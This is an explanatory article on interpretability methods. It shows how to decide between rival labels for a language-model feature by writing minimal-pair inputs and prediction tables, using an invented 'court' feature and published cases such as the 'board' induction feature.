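# Using minimal-pair inputs to decide between rival labels for a neural network feature

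## What a feature label claims, and why several labels can fit the same evidence

In research on the inner workings of neural networks, a feature is a neuron, or a direction in a network's internal activations, that researchers treat as one unit of analysis. A label is a short description of that unit in ordinary language, such as "legal topics" or "expressions of regret". Researchers use labels when they look for the source of a model's behaviour, audit the model for safety, or pick features to manipulate. Several labels can fit all the available evidence but predict different activations on an untested input, which makes them rivals. One easy way to choose between rivals is to write two nearly identical inputs on which they predict different activations, then run the network on both.

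### Tokens, neurons and SAE features

A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and each of its layers computes a long list of numbers, $x$, at every token. The simplest kind of feature is a neuron, which is a single entry in such a list, and its activation is the value of that entry at a given token. Neurons are awkward units to study because most respond to several unrelated kinds of text. *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models* (Paulo, Mallen and colleagues, 2024) starts from this problem.

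The usual remedy is a sparse autoencoder (SAE), a second network that rewrites $x$ as a sum of a few directions from a large dictionary. Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *DECODE*, give its standard form. An encoder turns $x$ into a much longer list $f$, and a decoder rebuilds an approximation of $x$ from it:

$$f = \mathrm{ReLU}(W_{\text{enc}}\,x + b_{\text{enc}}), \qquad \hat{x} = W_{\text{dec}}\,f + b_{\text{dec}}$$

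ReLU replaces every negative number with zero. Each entry $f_i$ is the activation of one feature, and column $i$ of $W_{\text{dec}}$ is that feature's direction. Training rewards a close match between $\hat{x}$ and $x$ and penalises activity in $f$, so typically fewer than 1% of the features are active on any one input. In the SAE that Kim and colleagues examined, for layer 31 of the open-weight model Gemma-2-9b, $x$ has 3,584 entries and $f$ has 16,384. Other dictionaries have as many as 262,144 features.

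Nothing in this training supplies names. Whatever a feature stands for, somebody has to work it out afterwards.

### The usual labelling procedure

The pipeline of Paulo and colleagues is a good example of how people label features. They first ran the model over ten million tokens of text and recorded where each feature was active. For each feature, they then took 40 snippets of 32 tokens, marked the active tokens, noted the strength of each activation, and asked a second language model for a concise description of what the snippets had in common. A person could also read the snippets and write the description, but couldn't do this for all 16,384 features. Finally, a language model used the label to make predictions about other snippets.

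Detection scoring is the simplest version of that last step. The scorer is given the label and a snippet and predicts whether the feature is active anywhere in the snippet. The score is its accuracy over a mix of activating and non-activating snippets. EleutherAI, the research group behind the pipeline, described an early version in a July 2024 blog post that used five activating snippets from each tenth of the activation range and twenty randomly chosen non-activating ones. Scores well short of perfect count as good. For example, *Sparse Autoencoders Can Capture Language-Specific Concepts Across Diverse Languages* (2025) reports a median detection accuracy of 0.75 and treats it as a sign that most of its labels are faithful.

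The choice of snippets shown to the labeller can change the label. Many pipelines show only the snippets that activate the feature most strongly, and Paulo and colleagues found that this produces specific labels that don't fit weaker activations. Sampling across the whole range of activations produces labels that cover more cases but are sometimes too vague to mean much.

A label also applies to text outside the sample, so it goes beyond what its snippets show. *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP* (Lamsiyah, Danilov and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 138 studies, therefore treats a feature description as a hypothesis and grades the support for it. Support is weak if the label rests only on selected activating examples. It is moderate if the label predicts activation on unseen positive and negative examples, which is about the most that detection scoring can show.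 Stronger support requires hard negatives and counterexamples, which are texts similar enough to the activating ones to expose a wrong label.

### Five snippets, three labels

An illustration, with invented text, shows why the middle grade can leave a question open. Suppose that these are a feature's five most strongly activating snippets:

1. The appeals court upheld the conviction on Tuesday, citing the testimony of two witnesses.
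2. A federal court in Ohio blocked the merger pending a full hearing.
3. The defendant will appear before the county court next month to answer the charges.
4. Lawyers for the ministry told the court that the documents remained classified.
5. The supreme court declined to hear the company's appeal, leaving the fine in place.

"Legal topics", "the word *court*" and "formal news prose" each fit all five. This is because the three properties often occur together in ordinary text, whatever the feature responds to. Reporters who write about trials write formally and can hardly avoid the word "court".

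The marks on the active tokens are weak evidence for choosing between a word label and a topic label. If the activation peaks on "court" every time, that favours the word label a little, but a feature for legal topics might well peak on the most legal word in the sentence. Features for topics do behave like this. Ronge, Maier and Eberhardt (2026), in *When the Coffee Feature Activates on Coffins*, studied a feature in Llama 3.1 8B, an open-weight language model, with the label "mentions of coffee and related terms". It was active on "coffee" and "espresso", and more weakly on words further from coffee. It was also active on German and Japanese translations of the same passage. In a later layer they found a feature with almost the same label, "references to coffee", that was also active on "coffin". Its trigger seems to be the token "coff", and a labeller who saw only texts about coffee would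 have had no reason to suspect it. A third feature, supposedly for exposure to hazards or influential experiences, was active on the exposure settings of a camera. Ronge and colleagues picked these cases by hand, so we can't tell from them how common such faulty labels are, but they do show that topic and word form can be confused when labelling features in real models.

Detection scoring would help rule out only one of the three court labels. News is common on the web, so some of the randomly chosen negatives would be news stories with no court in them, and "formal news prose" would score lower because of them. The other two labels would score nearly the same, because a random snippet is likely to be about a recipe or a printer driver, and both labels correctly predict that the feature won't activate on such text. EleutherAI acknowledges in its post that randomly sampled counterexamples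 are a weak test of whether a label is too broad.

When the evidence doesn't decide between labels, the wording of the labelling prompt can determine which one is chosen. *Beyond Token Scale* (2026) uses a prompt that requires a topic, domain, style, intent or discourse function and forbids looking for a trigger token. This is reasonable because each feature there has a single activation for a whole 128-token passage. *Superposition Without Interference?* (2026) instead requires something the labeller can point to in the marked tokens. Given the five snippets above, the first prompt would push a labeller towards "legal news" and the second towards "the word *court*", regardless of what the feature does.

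### Why more snippets of the same kind do not help

The natural response is to collect more examples. Paulo and colleagues tried showing the labeller a larger number and found only slightly higher scores. Some of the reason is visible in the odds form of Bayes' rule, which says how an observation $E$ should shift belief between two labels:

$$\frac{P(L_1 \mid E)}{P(L_2 \mid E)} = \frac{P(L_1)}{P(L_2)} \times \frac{P(E \mid L_1)}{P(E \mid L_2)}$$

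Let $E$ be "the feature is active on this court report". If $E$ has a probability of 0.9 under both labels, the last fraction is 1 and the odds don't change, even after a hundred more such reports.

The sentence "ugh, the tennis court is flooded again" contains the word but is not about the topic. If the probability of activation on this sentence is 0.9 under the word label and 0.05 under the topic label (both numbers are invented), observing activation once multiplies the odds in favour of the word label by 18.

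A large enough sample will eventually include a tennis court, but that may take many snippets. Suppose the word label is true and one in fifty uses of "court" in the corpus has nothing to do with law, again an invented rate. Then a random sample of 40 activating snippets has a probability of $0.98^{40}$, or about 45%, of containing only legal uses. Sampling from the top of the activation range could make an all-legal sample more likely if the feature is a little weaker on the non-legal uses.

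More data settles some disputes between labels. EleutherAI's post gives the example of a feature that is active on "stop" after "don't" or "won't". A labeller who saw only "don't stop" would write too narrow a label, but a few more snippets would correct it because "won't stop" is common. How much more sampling helps depends on how often ordinary text contains one of the candidate properties without the other.

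Changing the corpus is a cruder way to separate rival labels. *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT* (2021) describes neurons in BERT, an earlier language model, that seemed to encode a single simple concept. The patterns did not hold when the experimenters ran the same model on a different dataset. They recommended using several datasets, which is sound advice, though a second corpus may have the same correlation as the first.

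Correlated concepts may be mixed in the feature itself as well as in the evidence about it, since the SAE also learned from ordinary text. *From Isolation to Entanglement* (2025) tests whether methods such as SAEs still keep concepts apart when they are correlated. It uses 382,459 generated sentences with known voice, tense, sentiment and domain, and oversamples those in which two chosen values, such as positive sentiment and the science domain, occur together. If a method fails to separate the two, the labels "positive sentiment" and "science" may each be only partly right, and choosing one over the other would be a mistake.

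All of this concerns one feature with many candidate labels. Giving many features the same label is a separate fault. *Descriptive Collision in Sparse Autoencoder Auto-Interpretability* (McCann, 2026) gives the example of "plural nouns", which was the label for 101 features.

### Minimal pairs, ablation and steering

The tennis sentence has a weakness as a test, because it differs from the court reports in tone, length and punctuation as well as topic. If the feature stayed inactive on it, that would be evidence against the word label, but nobody could tell which of these differences was responsible.

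Linguists deal with this with minimal pairs, two forms that differ in only one respect. For example, "pat" and "bat" show that English speakers distinguish the sounds "p" and "b". The method also works for grammar. In *Learning to Recognize Dialect Features*, Demszky, Sharma and colleagues (2020) wrote minimal pairs for 22 traits of Indian English ("feature" in the title means a dialect trait, not part of a neural network). For each trait, they wrote a short example that had it, then edited the example to remove it. For instance, they changed "chair is black" to "the chair is black". The edited sentence is more informative than a sentence that just lacks the trait, because it shows a place where the trait could have appeared but did not.

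They also tested such pairs as training data for a classifier. Across ten traits, training on 113 handwritten examples, about five pairs per trait, gave an average score of 0.848, where guessing gets 0.5. Training on 9,392 annotated utterances from a corpus gave 0.842. The corpus did better with a second classifier design, and the full corpus also did better on a measure based on precision and recall. Training a classifier is different from testing a label, but the comparison gives some idea of how useful a few well-chosen contrasts can be.

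A minimal pair for testing a network feature is two inputs that differ in one chosen property and are otherwise as alike as possible. An invented example is "After the hearing, the court was empty" and "After the match, the court was empty", with the activation measured at "court". The model reads from left to right, so the word that differs has to come before "court". The label "legal topics" predicts a lower activation in the second sentence, while the label "the word *court*" predicts hardly any change. One of the three experts who tried Kim and colleagues' labelling tool wanted to type in new text and see whether the feature became active, because the fixed snippets were not enough to answer the question.

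Two further tools act on the network itself. Ablation removes a feature's contribution while the model runs, usually by setting its activation to zero. If the output then changes as a label predicts, that is evidence that the feature affected the output on that input.

Steering increases a feature's contribution while the model runs. When Ronge and colleagues strengthened the first of their coffee features, the model completed "My favorite drink is" with coffee instead of a margarita.

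### Input labels and output labels

Pairs of inputs test an input label, which describes the inputs that make a feature active, while interventions test an output label, which describes what the feature makes the model do. The two labels can agree. When Ronge and colleagues strongly suppressed the "coff" feature in a sentence about a funeral, the model wrote "casket" instead of "coffin", as the feature's activation pattern would suggest.

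A feature's input and output labels can also describe different concepts. *Enhancing Automated Interpretability with Output-Centric Feature Descriptions* (Gur-Arieh, Mayan and colleagues, 2025) shows a feature that is active mainly on text about business competition and finance, and that pushes the model towards the concept of war. The two are related (trade wars, bidding wars), but no one would guess either from the other. In a starker case from EleutherAI's post, a feature is active on function words and punctuation with no visible pattern, but it promotes "she" and "her". An input label for this feature would be close to useless, while the output label is short and clear.

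Gur-Arieh and colleagues compared two labels for each of 100 SAE features: an input label, written from text that activates the feature, and an output label, written from the words that the feature's direction promotes most. The two labels were similar for 41% of the features. For 23%, they described different aspects of the feature and gave a fuller account together, and for another 23%, the output label was a more general version of the input label. The remaining 13% had no clear relation. The comparison included only input labels that had passed an input-based test and output labels that had passed an output-based test, so careless labelling is unlikely to explain most of the differences.

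Before comparing two labels, it helps to check that both describe what activates the feature or both describe what it promotes. "Active on business text" and "promotes talk of war" look like rival labels, and a tester could spend a long time writing pairs to decide between them even though both are true of the feature.

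## Listing the rival labels and writing down what each predicts

A test can only rule out labels that somebody has thought of, so the first step is to list the candidates. Each label needs wording precise enough to predict whether the feature is active on any token in any text. Otherwise, people can reinterpret the label to fit whatever the feature does.

### Where rival labels come from

The tokens at which a feature is most active are the obvious starting point, and they usually support labels at several levels of generality. Boggust, Ren and colleagues (2025) surveyed thousands of features by hand and built a small formal language for describing them, *Semantic Regexes*, which gives these levels useful names. A symbol is an exact string, such as "color". A lexeme is a word in all its forms, so it also covers "colors" and "coloring". A field is a category of meaning, such as colour, which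 includes "red" and "blue". A context limits any of these to one kind of text, so colour words in a political context include "Green Party" but not "green apple".

For the five court snippets, this vocabulary gives four labels: the exact token "court", the word with its plural, a category such as "public institutions", and "the word *court* in legal text". If the feature was inactive on "ministry" in the fourth snippet, that is already evidence against the institutions label. The legal-text label is a strong rival but easy to miss, because people argue about whether a feature responds to the word or the topic and forget that it may require both.

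Labellers also tend to think of meaning before form. They can correct for this with the list in *Finding Neurons in a Haystack* (Gurnee, Nanda and colleagues, 2023), which searched seven language models for neurons that track more than 100 properties of text. These include language, document type, part of speech, grammatical role, verb tense, capitalisation and white space. Position in the sentence and the next token are also candidates. Many of these fail on the evidence already collected. In the snippets, "court" is the third word three times but the seventh or eighth in the others, it is the subject of only three sentences, and the words after it ("upheld", "in", "next", "that", "declined") have nothing obvious in common.

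Rival labels can also come from features that are active on similar text. Gurnee and colleagues give the example of a feature for politicians, which overlaps with a feature for people in general and another for anything political. Comparing politicians' names with random tokens can't exclude the "people" label, since few random tokens are about people, and comparing them with other people's names can't exclude the "political" label. The tester needs both labels on the list to notice that the examples must include a tennis player and a political party.

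Running the labeller several times is an easy way to get more candidate labels. Boggust and colleagues gave labelling methods different random samples of the same feature's activating examples and measured how often the descriptions were identical. Descriptions in their formal language were identical 33.6% of the time. Of two standard methods that write ordinary English, one gave identical descriptions 12.2% of the time and the other never did. Many of the differences are presumably paraphrases, but some will be real disagreements. Language-model agents can also propose several labels at once.

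### Turning a label into a rule

Huang, Geiger and colleagues (2023), in *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons*, show how to make a label testable. They treat the label $E$ as a set of strings, written $[\![E]\!]$, and read it as the claim that, for every input $q$ in a test set $Q$,

$$a(q) > 0 \iff q \in [\![E]\!]$$

where $a(q)$ is the activation. The label "years between 2000 and 2003" then predicts activity on "2000", "2001", "2002" and "2003", and inactivity on "pizza" and "$5.75". It can fail in two ways: the feature is inactive where the label predicts activity, or active where the label predicts none. The full set is infinite (it also contains "the year before 2002"), so a tester works with a finite sample of it. For a feature whose activation depends on the surrounding text, the members of the set have to be tokens in context instead of bare strings. A threshold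 above zero may also make sense if weak activations are noisy, as long as the tester fixes it in advance.

Plausible labels often do badly when read this strictly. Huang and colleagues tested 300 labels that GPT-4 had written for neurons in the older language model GPT-2 XL, all of which had scored well on the original test. The neurons were active on 64% of the inputs where the labels predicted activity, and the labels predicted activity on only half of the inputs where the neurons were active. One label was 'the word "most" and words related to comparison'. The neuron was active on "most" in a sentence about "most people", but inactive on it in "the most talented artist". Two sentences are too few to settle the question, but they suggest a new rival, "*most* in the sense of *the majority of*", which a looser reading would have hidden.

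Some labels are worded so that almost no result can count against them. Huang and colleagues quote the label "sentence-ending punctuation, specifically periods". It fits a neuron that is active on question marks, because they end sentences, and also one that is inactive on them, because they aren't periods. The phrase "related to", which appears in more than 30% of the labels in that dataset, causes the same problem. "Mentions of pizza and related food items" might cover other Italian dishes, or mozzarella, or both. The remedy is to split such a label into two rivals, such as "sentence-ending punctuation" and "periods", which predict different results on a question mark.

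Extra words in a label can also mislead. Boggust and colleagues asked 24 AI experts to read a feature's label, then write three phrases that would activate the feature and one near miss that would not. One feature was active on variants of "expected to", but its English label added that the phrase indicates anticipation of future events. One participant therefore offered, as a near miss, a sentence that only mentioned the phrase "expected to", but the feature was strongly active on it. Another participant read a label about hours "in the 'p.m.' format" to mean any time in the evening and left out "p.m.", which had to be present for the feature to activate. For 9 of the 12 features, participants separated activating phrases from near misses at least as well with labels in the formal language as with English labels.

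Writing labels in a formal language still leaves some decisions to the tester. A label for musicians written this way wrongly implied that "guitarist" would strongly activate a feature for famous musicians like Taylor Swift, and the language doesn't specify whether the symbol "fruit" also covers "Fruit". For the court feature, the tester has to decide whether "the word *court*" includes "Court", "courts", "courtyard" and the verb in "to court voters". Any of these choices is defensible if the tester makes it before seeing the activations.

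### How two labels can be related

Once each label is a set, two labels can be related in only a few ways. Write $A$ for the tokens in context on which one label predicts activity and $B$ for those on which the other does. The inputs that separate the labels are the ones in exactly one of the two sets:

$$(A \setminus B) \cup (B \setminus A)$$

*Confirmation, Disconfirmation, and Information in Hypothesis Testing* (Klayman and Ha, 1987) works through these relations for a person's guess and the true rule in an experiment by the psychologist Peter Wason. Wason told people that 2, 4, 6 fit a rule and asked them to find the rule by proposing other triples. Many guessed "increasing by 2" and proposed triples like 6, 8, 10. These always fit, because the rule was "increasing numbers". People could have discovered their mistake only by proposing a triple that their guess excluded, such as 2, 4,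 7.

When one label is broader than the other, only inputs that fit the broader label but not the narrower one can separate them. For "*court* in legal text" and "the word *court*", that means a non-legal use of "court". Random texts rarely include such inputs. Huang and colleagues imagine a neuron that is active only on "2000" but is labeled "year 2000 and 2001". If one text in a thousand contains "2001", the five random texts in the original GPT-4 test have about a 0.5% chance of including such a text.

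The labels "the word *court*" and "legal topics" overlap, but each covers inputs that the other excludes. In principle, one sentence containing "tennis court" would be enough to choose between them. If the feature is inactive on that sentence, the result counts against the word label, but it fits both "legal topics" and a third label, "*court* in legal text". Separating those two requires a legal text without the word "court". It helps to test inputs that fit only the first label and inputs that fit only the second, because a feature that needs both properties, or responds to either, will otherwise look like a feature for one of them.

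Two labels that fit the same marked tokens can't be disjoint, since they share those tokens. Rival labels can be disjoint when the evidence is coarser than the labels. Gurnee and colleagues point out that averaging activations over a whole French passage can't distinguish a feature for French nouns from a feature for French verbs. Almost any French sentence contains both. Reading the activation at single tokens solves this, and any noun or verb is then enough to decide between the labels.

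Finally, two labels may pick out exactly the same inputs, in which case Klayman and Ha count them as the same rule. Boggust and colleagues give "German" and "German in the context of Germany" as two ways to describe one feature, and the shorter is easier to read. It is harder to choose between labels that differ in principle but never on the inputs that anyone can run. If software always puts a special marker at the start of the text, "active on the start marker" and "active at the first position" make the same predictions for every input. The tester has to move the marker or admit that the question is open.

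Wason's task also gives some support for naming rival labels. In a later version that Klayman and Ha describe, the experimenters sorted triples into "DAX" and "MED" instead of right and wrong. People then treated the two as separate hypotheses, looked for examples of each, and succeeded much more often. Naming a rival may help a label tester in the same way, because examples of "formal news prose" are easier to look for than counterexamples to "legal topics".

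### A prediction table

The next step is to write down what each label predicts for each input before running the model. The table below does this for four court labels, using sentences and predictions invented for illustration. In each sentence, the revealing words come before the read position, the token at which the tester measures the activation.

| | Input | Read position | The word *court* | Legal topics | Formal news prose | *Court* in legal text |
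|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Officials said on Monday that the ruling came from the high court. | court | active | active | active | active |
| 2 | Whisk the egg whites until they form soft peaks. | peaks | inactive | inactive | inactive | inactive |
| 3 | Officials said on Tuesday that rain had flooded the tennis court. | court | active | inactive | active | inactive |
| 4 | Officials said on Monday that the ruling came from the tribunal. | tribunal | inactive | active | active | inactive |
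| 5 | ugh, rain has flooded the tennis court | court | active | inactive | inactive | inactive |
| 6 | ugh, my landlord is taking me to small claims, i need a lawyer | lawyer | inactive | active | inactive | inactive |

Rows 1 and 2 don't help choose between the labels, because all four make the same prediction. A standard detection test consists mostly of rows like these. They are still useful as controls. If the feature is inactive on row 1, either all four labels are in doubt or the measurement has gone wrong. Without row 1, a broken measurement that always returned zero would seem to support "*court* in legal text".

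Each label predicts a different pattern on rows 3 and 4, so in principle two inputs can separate the four labels. (In general, $k$ labels need at least $\log_2 k$ inputs, rounded up.) But these two rows can't show that all four labels are wrong, because each of the four possible outcomes matches one of them. Rows 3 to 6 have sixteen possible outcomes, and only four match a label. Any of the other twelve would indicate that the right label isn't on the list or that the activations don't follow a simple rule.

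### The "board" feature and its two rivals

Kissane, Krzyzanowski and colleagues (2024) ran a small test of this kind in *Interpreting Attention Layer Outputs with Sparse Autoencoders*. They trained an SAE on an attention layer, the part of a model that moves information between tokens, in the two-layer language model GELU-2L. One feature had the label "'board' is next by induction". Induction here means copying an earlier continuation. If "black" came before "board" earlier in the text, the model predicts "board" again at the next "black". The label therefore predicts that the feature will be active at the second occurrence of any token that was followed by "board" the first time.

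They first compared the feature with a simple program that flagged such cases. High activations matched the program's flags closely, but low activations included many false positives, some of which were looser cases of induction that the program had missed. In a million tokens, they found 68 places that the program flagged but where the feature was inactive. They checked all 68 by hand and judged that "board" was not a sensible prediction there, often because another continuation was a stronger candidate. In one example, from computer code, "on" is followed first by "Board" and then by a series of other words. Strictly, these are failures of the label as first written, and a better version would add "unless another token is a stronger candidate".

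This comparison supports the label but gives little evidence about its rivals, two of which Kissane and colleagues addressed in an appendix. One rival, "general induction", predicts that the feature is active at any repeated token, regardless of what followed it the first time. They ran the model on a repeated sequence of random tokens, which contains many cases of induction but almost none involving "board". The feature was active only in the "board" case.

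Under the other rival label, "'board' is next", the feature would be active whenever the model confidently predicts "board", for any reason. To test this, they wrote prompts in which "board" is the natural next token but has not occurred before, such as "In the classroom, the student ran her fingernails on a chalk". The feature was inactive. When they changed the prompt to mention a chalkboard in the classroom, the feature became active at the final "chalk".

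These tests fit into a prediction table, with the result in the last column:

| Input and read position | "board" by induction | General induction | "board" is next | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Repeated random tokens, at a token that came before something else | inactive | active | inactive | inactive |
| Repeated random tokens, at the token that came before "board" | active | active | active | active |
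| Fingernails prompt with no earlier chalkboard, at "chalk" | inactive | inactive | active | inactive |
| Fingernails prompt with an earlier chalkboard, at "chalk" | active | active | active | active |

The proposed label is narrower than both rivals, so every input that activates the feature as the label predicts also fits the rivals, and no number of such inputs could have decided between the three labels. Two rows do distinguish them, because a rival predicts activity there and the feature stays inactive. The other two rows are controls, which show that the feature can be active in random text and in a sentence about fingernails.

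The test has limits. The appendix prints one pair of chalk prompts and gives no count of the others. Adding a chalkboard creates induction, but it also puts the token "board" into the text, so another rival label, "'board' has occurred before and is likely to come next", fits all four rows. A prompt that mentions a motherboard and ends in "chalk" would separate this rival from the original label.

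Evidence from inside the model helps a little. A single attention head, which Kissane and colleagues had identified as performing induction, accounted for 94% of the variance in the feature's activation. They also ablated the feature over 10 million tokens and found that 82% of the resulting increase in prediction error came from places where "board" was the correct next token. The ablation result counts against the "general induction" label, but the label "'board' is next" also predicts it, so the chalk prompts were still necessary.

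Kissane and colleagues also found 586 features that draw mainly on the same head as this feature. Of these, 450 passed a rough test for induction on some particular token, compared with 3 of 500 control features. The label "induction" would therefore fit hundreds of features without distinguishing between them.

### When many features share one label

McCann calls this problem descriptive collision and measured it in a set of labels that experts had written by hand. The set covers 722 features from two language models, Gemma 2 2B and Pythia 70M, but has only 235 distinct labels. Most of the features (82.1%) share a label with at least one other, and 40.3% share it with at least nine others. Identifying one feature out of 722 takes about 9.5 bits, and the label supplies 6.65 on average. That leaves 2.85 bits, equivalent to choosing among about seven features.

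The annotators' notes suggest what the most common label, "plural nouns" (101 features), leaves out. The annotators describe some of these features as active in algebra, some in scientific text or code, some in several languages, and some as predicting "are" or "were". One note adds "not sure if spurious". Each of these notes can serve as a rival to "plural nouns". Vague labels for neurons have the same problem. Huang and colleagues warn that "numerical values" could describe both a neuron that detects a number and one that compares two numbers.

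McCann's proposed remedy is a discrimination score, which measures whether a label can tell its feature apart from similar ones. For a feature $f$ with label $L_f$, take the $k$ other features whose activity overlaps most with that of $f$ on a reference set of texts, and call this group $D(f)$. For each neighbour $g$ in the group, draw pairs of texts: $t^+$, on which $f$ is active and $g$ is not, and $t^-$, on which $g$ is active and $f$ is not. A language model acting as judge sees only the label and one text at a time, and estimates the probability $J$ that the feature is active. The score is

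$$S_{\text{disc}}(f, L_f) = \frac{1}{k} \sum_{g \in D(f)} \mathbb{E}_{(t^+,\,t^-)}\Big[\mathbf{1}\{J(t^+, L_f) > J(t^-, L_f)\}\Big]$$

The indicator $\mathbf{1}\{\cdot\}$ is 1 if the judge gives the higher probability to the correct text and 0 otherwise, so the score is the share of pairs the judge gets right, averaged over the neighbours. A label that fits both features equally well should get about 0.5, however well it predicts $f$ on ordinary text. The formula counts a tie as a failure, so a judge that gives both texts 0.9 would push the score towards zero. Counting ties as half would fix this.

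The texts $t^+$ and $t^-$ are also useful for testing a single feature, because they are natural examples of the inputs that a prediction table needs. Finding them required a second feature, with its own label, for comparison. They aren't a minimal pair, because two texts drawn from a corpus will differ in many ways at once.

McCann only reanalysed existing labels and didn't run the score at scale, so his work doesn't show how machine-written labels would do. He estimates that with 8 neighbours and 4 pairs for each, the score would take about 32 times as much compute as a single detection score. The result would also depend on how the experimenter picks the neighbours. The 82.1% figure needs some caution too. The paper gives 470 features for one model and 277 for the other, a total of 747, and mentions removing only one duplicate. More importantly, the fifteen most common labels are all about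 grammatical number or gender, so the annotators worked in a narrow area where collisions are likely. McCann expects automatic labels to collide at least as often, but a random sample of features from a large dictionary might well have fewer collisions than this one.

Some of the sharing is also legitimate. Of the 106 labels used more than once, 60 apply to features in at least two layers. A model may carry the same information about plural nouns through several layers, in which case the same label is correct for each of those features. This is a reason to be wary of McCann's easier alternative, which divides a label's detection score by the number of features that share it. It would divide the score of every "plural nouns" feature by 101, even where that label is correct.

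## Building the pairs, with topic against word form as the example

Once the prediction table shows which inputs to write, the hard part is changing one property without accidentally changing others. The example here uses two of the court labels, "the word *court*" and "legal topics". Its sentences and predictions are illustrations, not results.

### Starting from one sentence and editing it

A simple way to build inputs that separate these two labels is to start with a sentence on which both predict activity, such as "After the trial, the court was empty", and remove one property at a time.

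Replacing "trial" with "match" removes the legal topic. Both are short, common nouns for an event, so the length, word order and grammar stay the same. The word label predicts the same activation at "court" as before, while the topic label predicts a lower one. Replacing "court" with "hall" instead removes the word but keeps the legal topic, so the word label predicts a drop and the topic label predicts little change.

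What to hold fixed depends on the labels. Lamsiyah and colleagues point out that a control should preserve whatever the label treats as irrelevant, and that a feature for a word need not stay active when that word is replaced. Replacing "court" with "tribunal" is therefore a fair test of the label "legal topics", which predicts that the feature will stay active. Inactivity on "tribunal" does not count against the word label, which predicts that the feature will respond only to "court".

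Suitable pairs already exist for labels about grammar. *Do Language Models Encode Knowledge of Linguistic Constraint Violations?* (2026) applies SAEs from five models to BLiMP, a collection of sentence pairs on 13 grammatical phenomena. In each pair, one sentence follows a rule and the other breaks it. For most other labels, the tester has to write the pairs or ask a language model to draft them.

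Someone should check the edits. McAleese and Keane (2024), in *A Comparative Analysis of Counterfactual Explanation Methods for Text Classifiers*, use three criteria for an edited input: validity (the classifier's decision changes), sparsity (few words change) and plausibility (the result reads like normal text). Sparsity and plausibility apply to feature testing unchanged, but validity has to mean that the edit changes the property being tested. A person or a second model should judge whether "After the match" has nothing to do with law, without seeing any activations. If the tester discarded every pair on which the feature failed to respond to the edit, the test would almost always favor the topic label.

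McAleese and Keane compared five ways of generating edits and found that language models wrote the most natural ones but often failed to change the classifier's decision. Some of those failures may have been due to errors by the classifier. Machine-written edits still need human checks, and the share that needs correcting varies a lot. In *How Far Do Auto-Interpretation Labels Generalize*, Karne (2026) had a language model paraphrase 300 sentences and asked native speakers whether each paraphrase kept the meaning and sounded natural. They accepted 96.0% of the English paraphrases as written, but only 70.7% of the Serbian ones.

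It also helps to check that the model itself registers the edit. Scott, Pat and Liesaputra (2026), in *Divergent large language model predictions from convergent representations in ambiguous word pairs*, wrote pairs of sentences that use one word in two senses and compared the model's next-token predictions in the two contexts:

$$\sum_{w} p_1(w)\,\big[\log p_1(w) - \log p_2(w)\big]$$

Here $p_1(w)$ and $p_2(w)$ are the probabilities of token $w$ in the first and second contexts, and the sum is zero if the predictions are identical. They kept pairs that scored above 0.5, or above 1.0 for a stricter experiment. For the court pair, the tester could compare the model's predictions after "After the trial, the court" and "After the match, the court". If the predictions are nearly the same, the model may have ignored the difference between a trial and a match, and an unchanged activation would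 be weak evidence for the word label.

### The four sentences of the crossed set

One pair is rarely enough. As with the tennis court, a drop at "court" when "match" replaces "trial" fits both "legal topics" and "*court* in its legal sense". Making both edits in every combination gives a crossed set, "After the {trial|match}, the {court|hall} was empty". With the read position at the second noun, four labels make these predictions:

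| Input | The word *court* | Legal topic | *Court* in its legal sense | Either property |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| After the trial, the court was empty. | active | active | active | active |
| After the match, the court was empty. | active | inactive | inactive | active |
| After the trial, the hall was empty. | inactive | active | inactive | active |
| After the match, the hall was empty. | inactive | inactive | inactive | inactive |

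Every column is different, so the four sentences can separate all four labels. The last column shows why a single pair isn't enough. A feature that responds to either property stays active when "match" replaces "trial", so a tester who made only that edit would choose the word label. A tester who only replaced "court" with "hall" would also see it stay active, and would choose the topic label.

The set needs the bottom row even though none of the labels predicts activity there. In *Polysemanticity or Polysemy?*, Ait Hou and Hwa (2026) looked for SAE features that are about equally active on a word in two different senses. One feature in the language model GPT-2 met this condition for 232 words, including "foot", "church", "kick" and "cell". Its published label, "intensifying adjectives and adverbs describing sound or scale", was clearly wrong, and Ait Hou and Hwa concluded that it encodes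 word form. But the feature was active on 47.5% of all inputs. A feature that is active almost everywhere will also look the same on both senses of most words, so comparing the two "court" sentences can't distinguish it from a feature for the word. The bottom row can distinguish them, because a feature for the word should be inactive there.

The set also can't distinguish between some rival labels. For example, "*court* in its legal sense" and "the word *court* in legal text" make the same four predictions. The sentence "After the trial, the tennis court was empty" would separate them, because the text is partly about law but the court is for tennis. Since "tennis" adds a word, the sentence paired with it should have an extra word too, as in "After the trial, the county court was empty".

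### Choosing where to read the activation

A left-to-right language model computes the activation at token $t$ from that token and the ones before it:

$$a_t = g(x_1, x_2, \ldots, x_t)$$

If two inputs are identical up to and including token $t$, their activations at $t$ are identical too, whatever comes later. The mention of the trial or match therefore has to come before "court". In "The court was empty after the trial" and "The court was empty after the match", the model has processed only "The court" by the time it reaches "court", so the activation there is the same in both. The word label predicts an unchanged activation, so this pair would count as evidence for that label even if the label is wrong.

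The mistake is easy to make with sentences that seem well matched. Scott and colleagues give the pair "I went to the bank for money" and "I went to the bank for fishing", which differ only in the last word. The pair works well for comparing the model's predictions at the end of the sentence, but it would be useless for reading a feature at "bank".

Sometimes putting the cue first makes the sentence awkward. The tester can then repeat the target word, as in "The court was empty after the trial. The court", and read the activation at the second "court". Repetition may activate other features, such as induction features, so the sentence about the match should repeat the word too.

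Sentences with "hall" have no "court" token at which to measure the feature's activation. Measuring at "hall" instead keeps the position and the preceding text the same, but the result can mislead because "hall" has its own spelling and meaning. A feature for rooms could be active there whether or not a trial took place. A feature for legal topics might be strongly active at "trial" but inactive at "hall", which has little to do with law, and the measurement would then wrongly count against the topic label.

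Taking the maximum activation over the whole sentence would detect that topic feature, but it would not show which token produced the maximum. Suppose a feature has an activation of 8 at "trial" and zero everywhere else. Its maximum is 8 in both trial sentences and zero in both match sentences. The label "legal topics" predicts this pattern, but the feature might instead respond to the word "trial". Longer sentences also tend to have higher maxima because they have more tokens. The model already computes the activation at every token, so reporting the activation at the replacement token alongside the maximum takes almost no extra work. If the two values differ, the tester can check where the maximum occurred.

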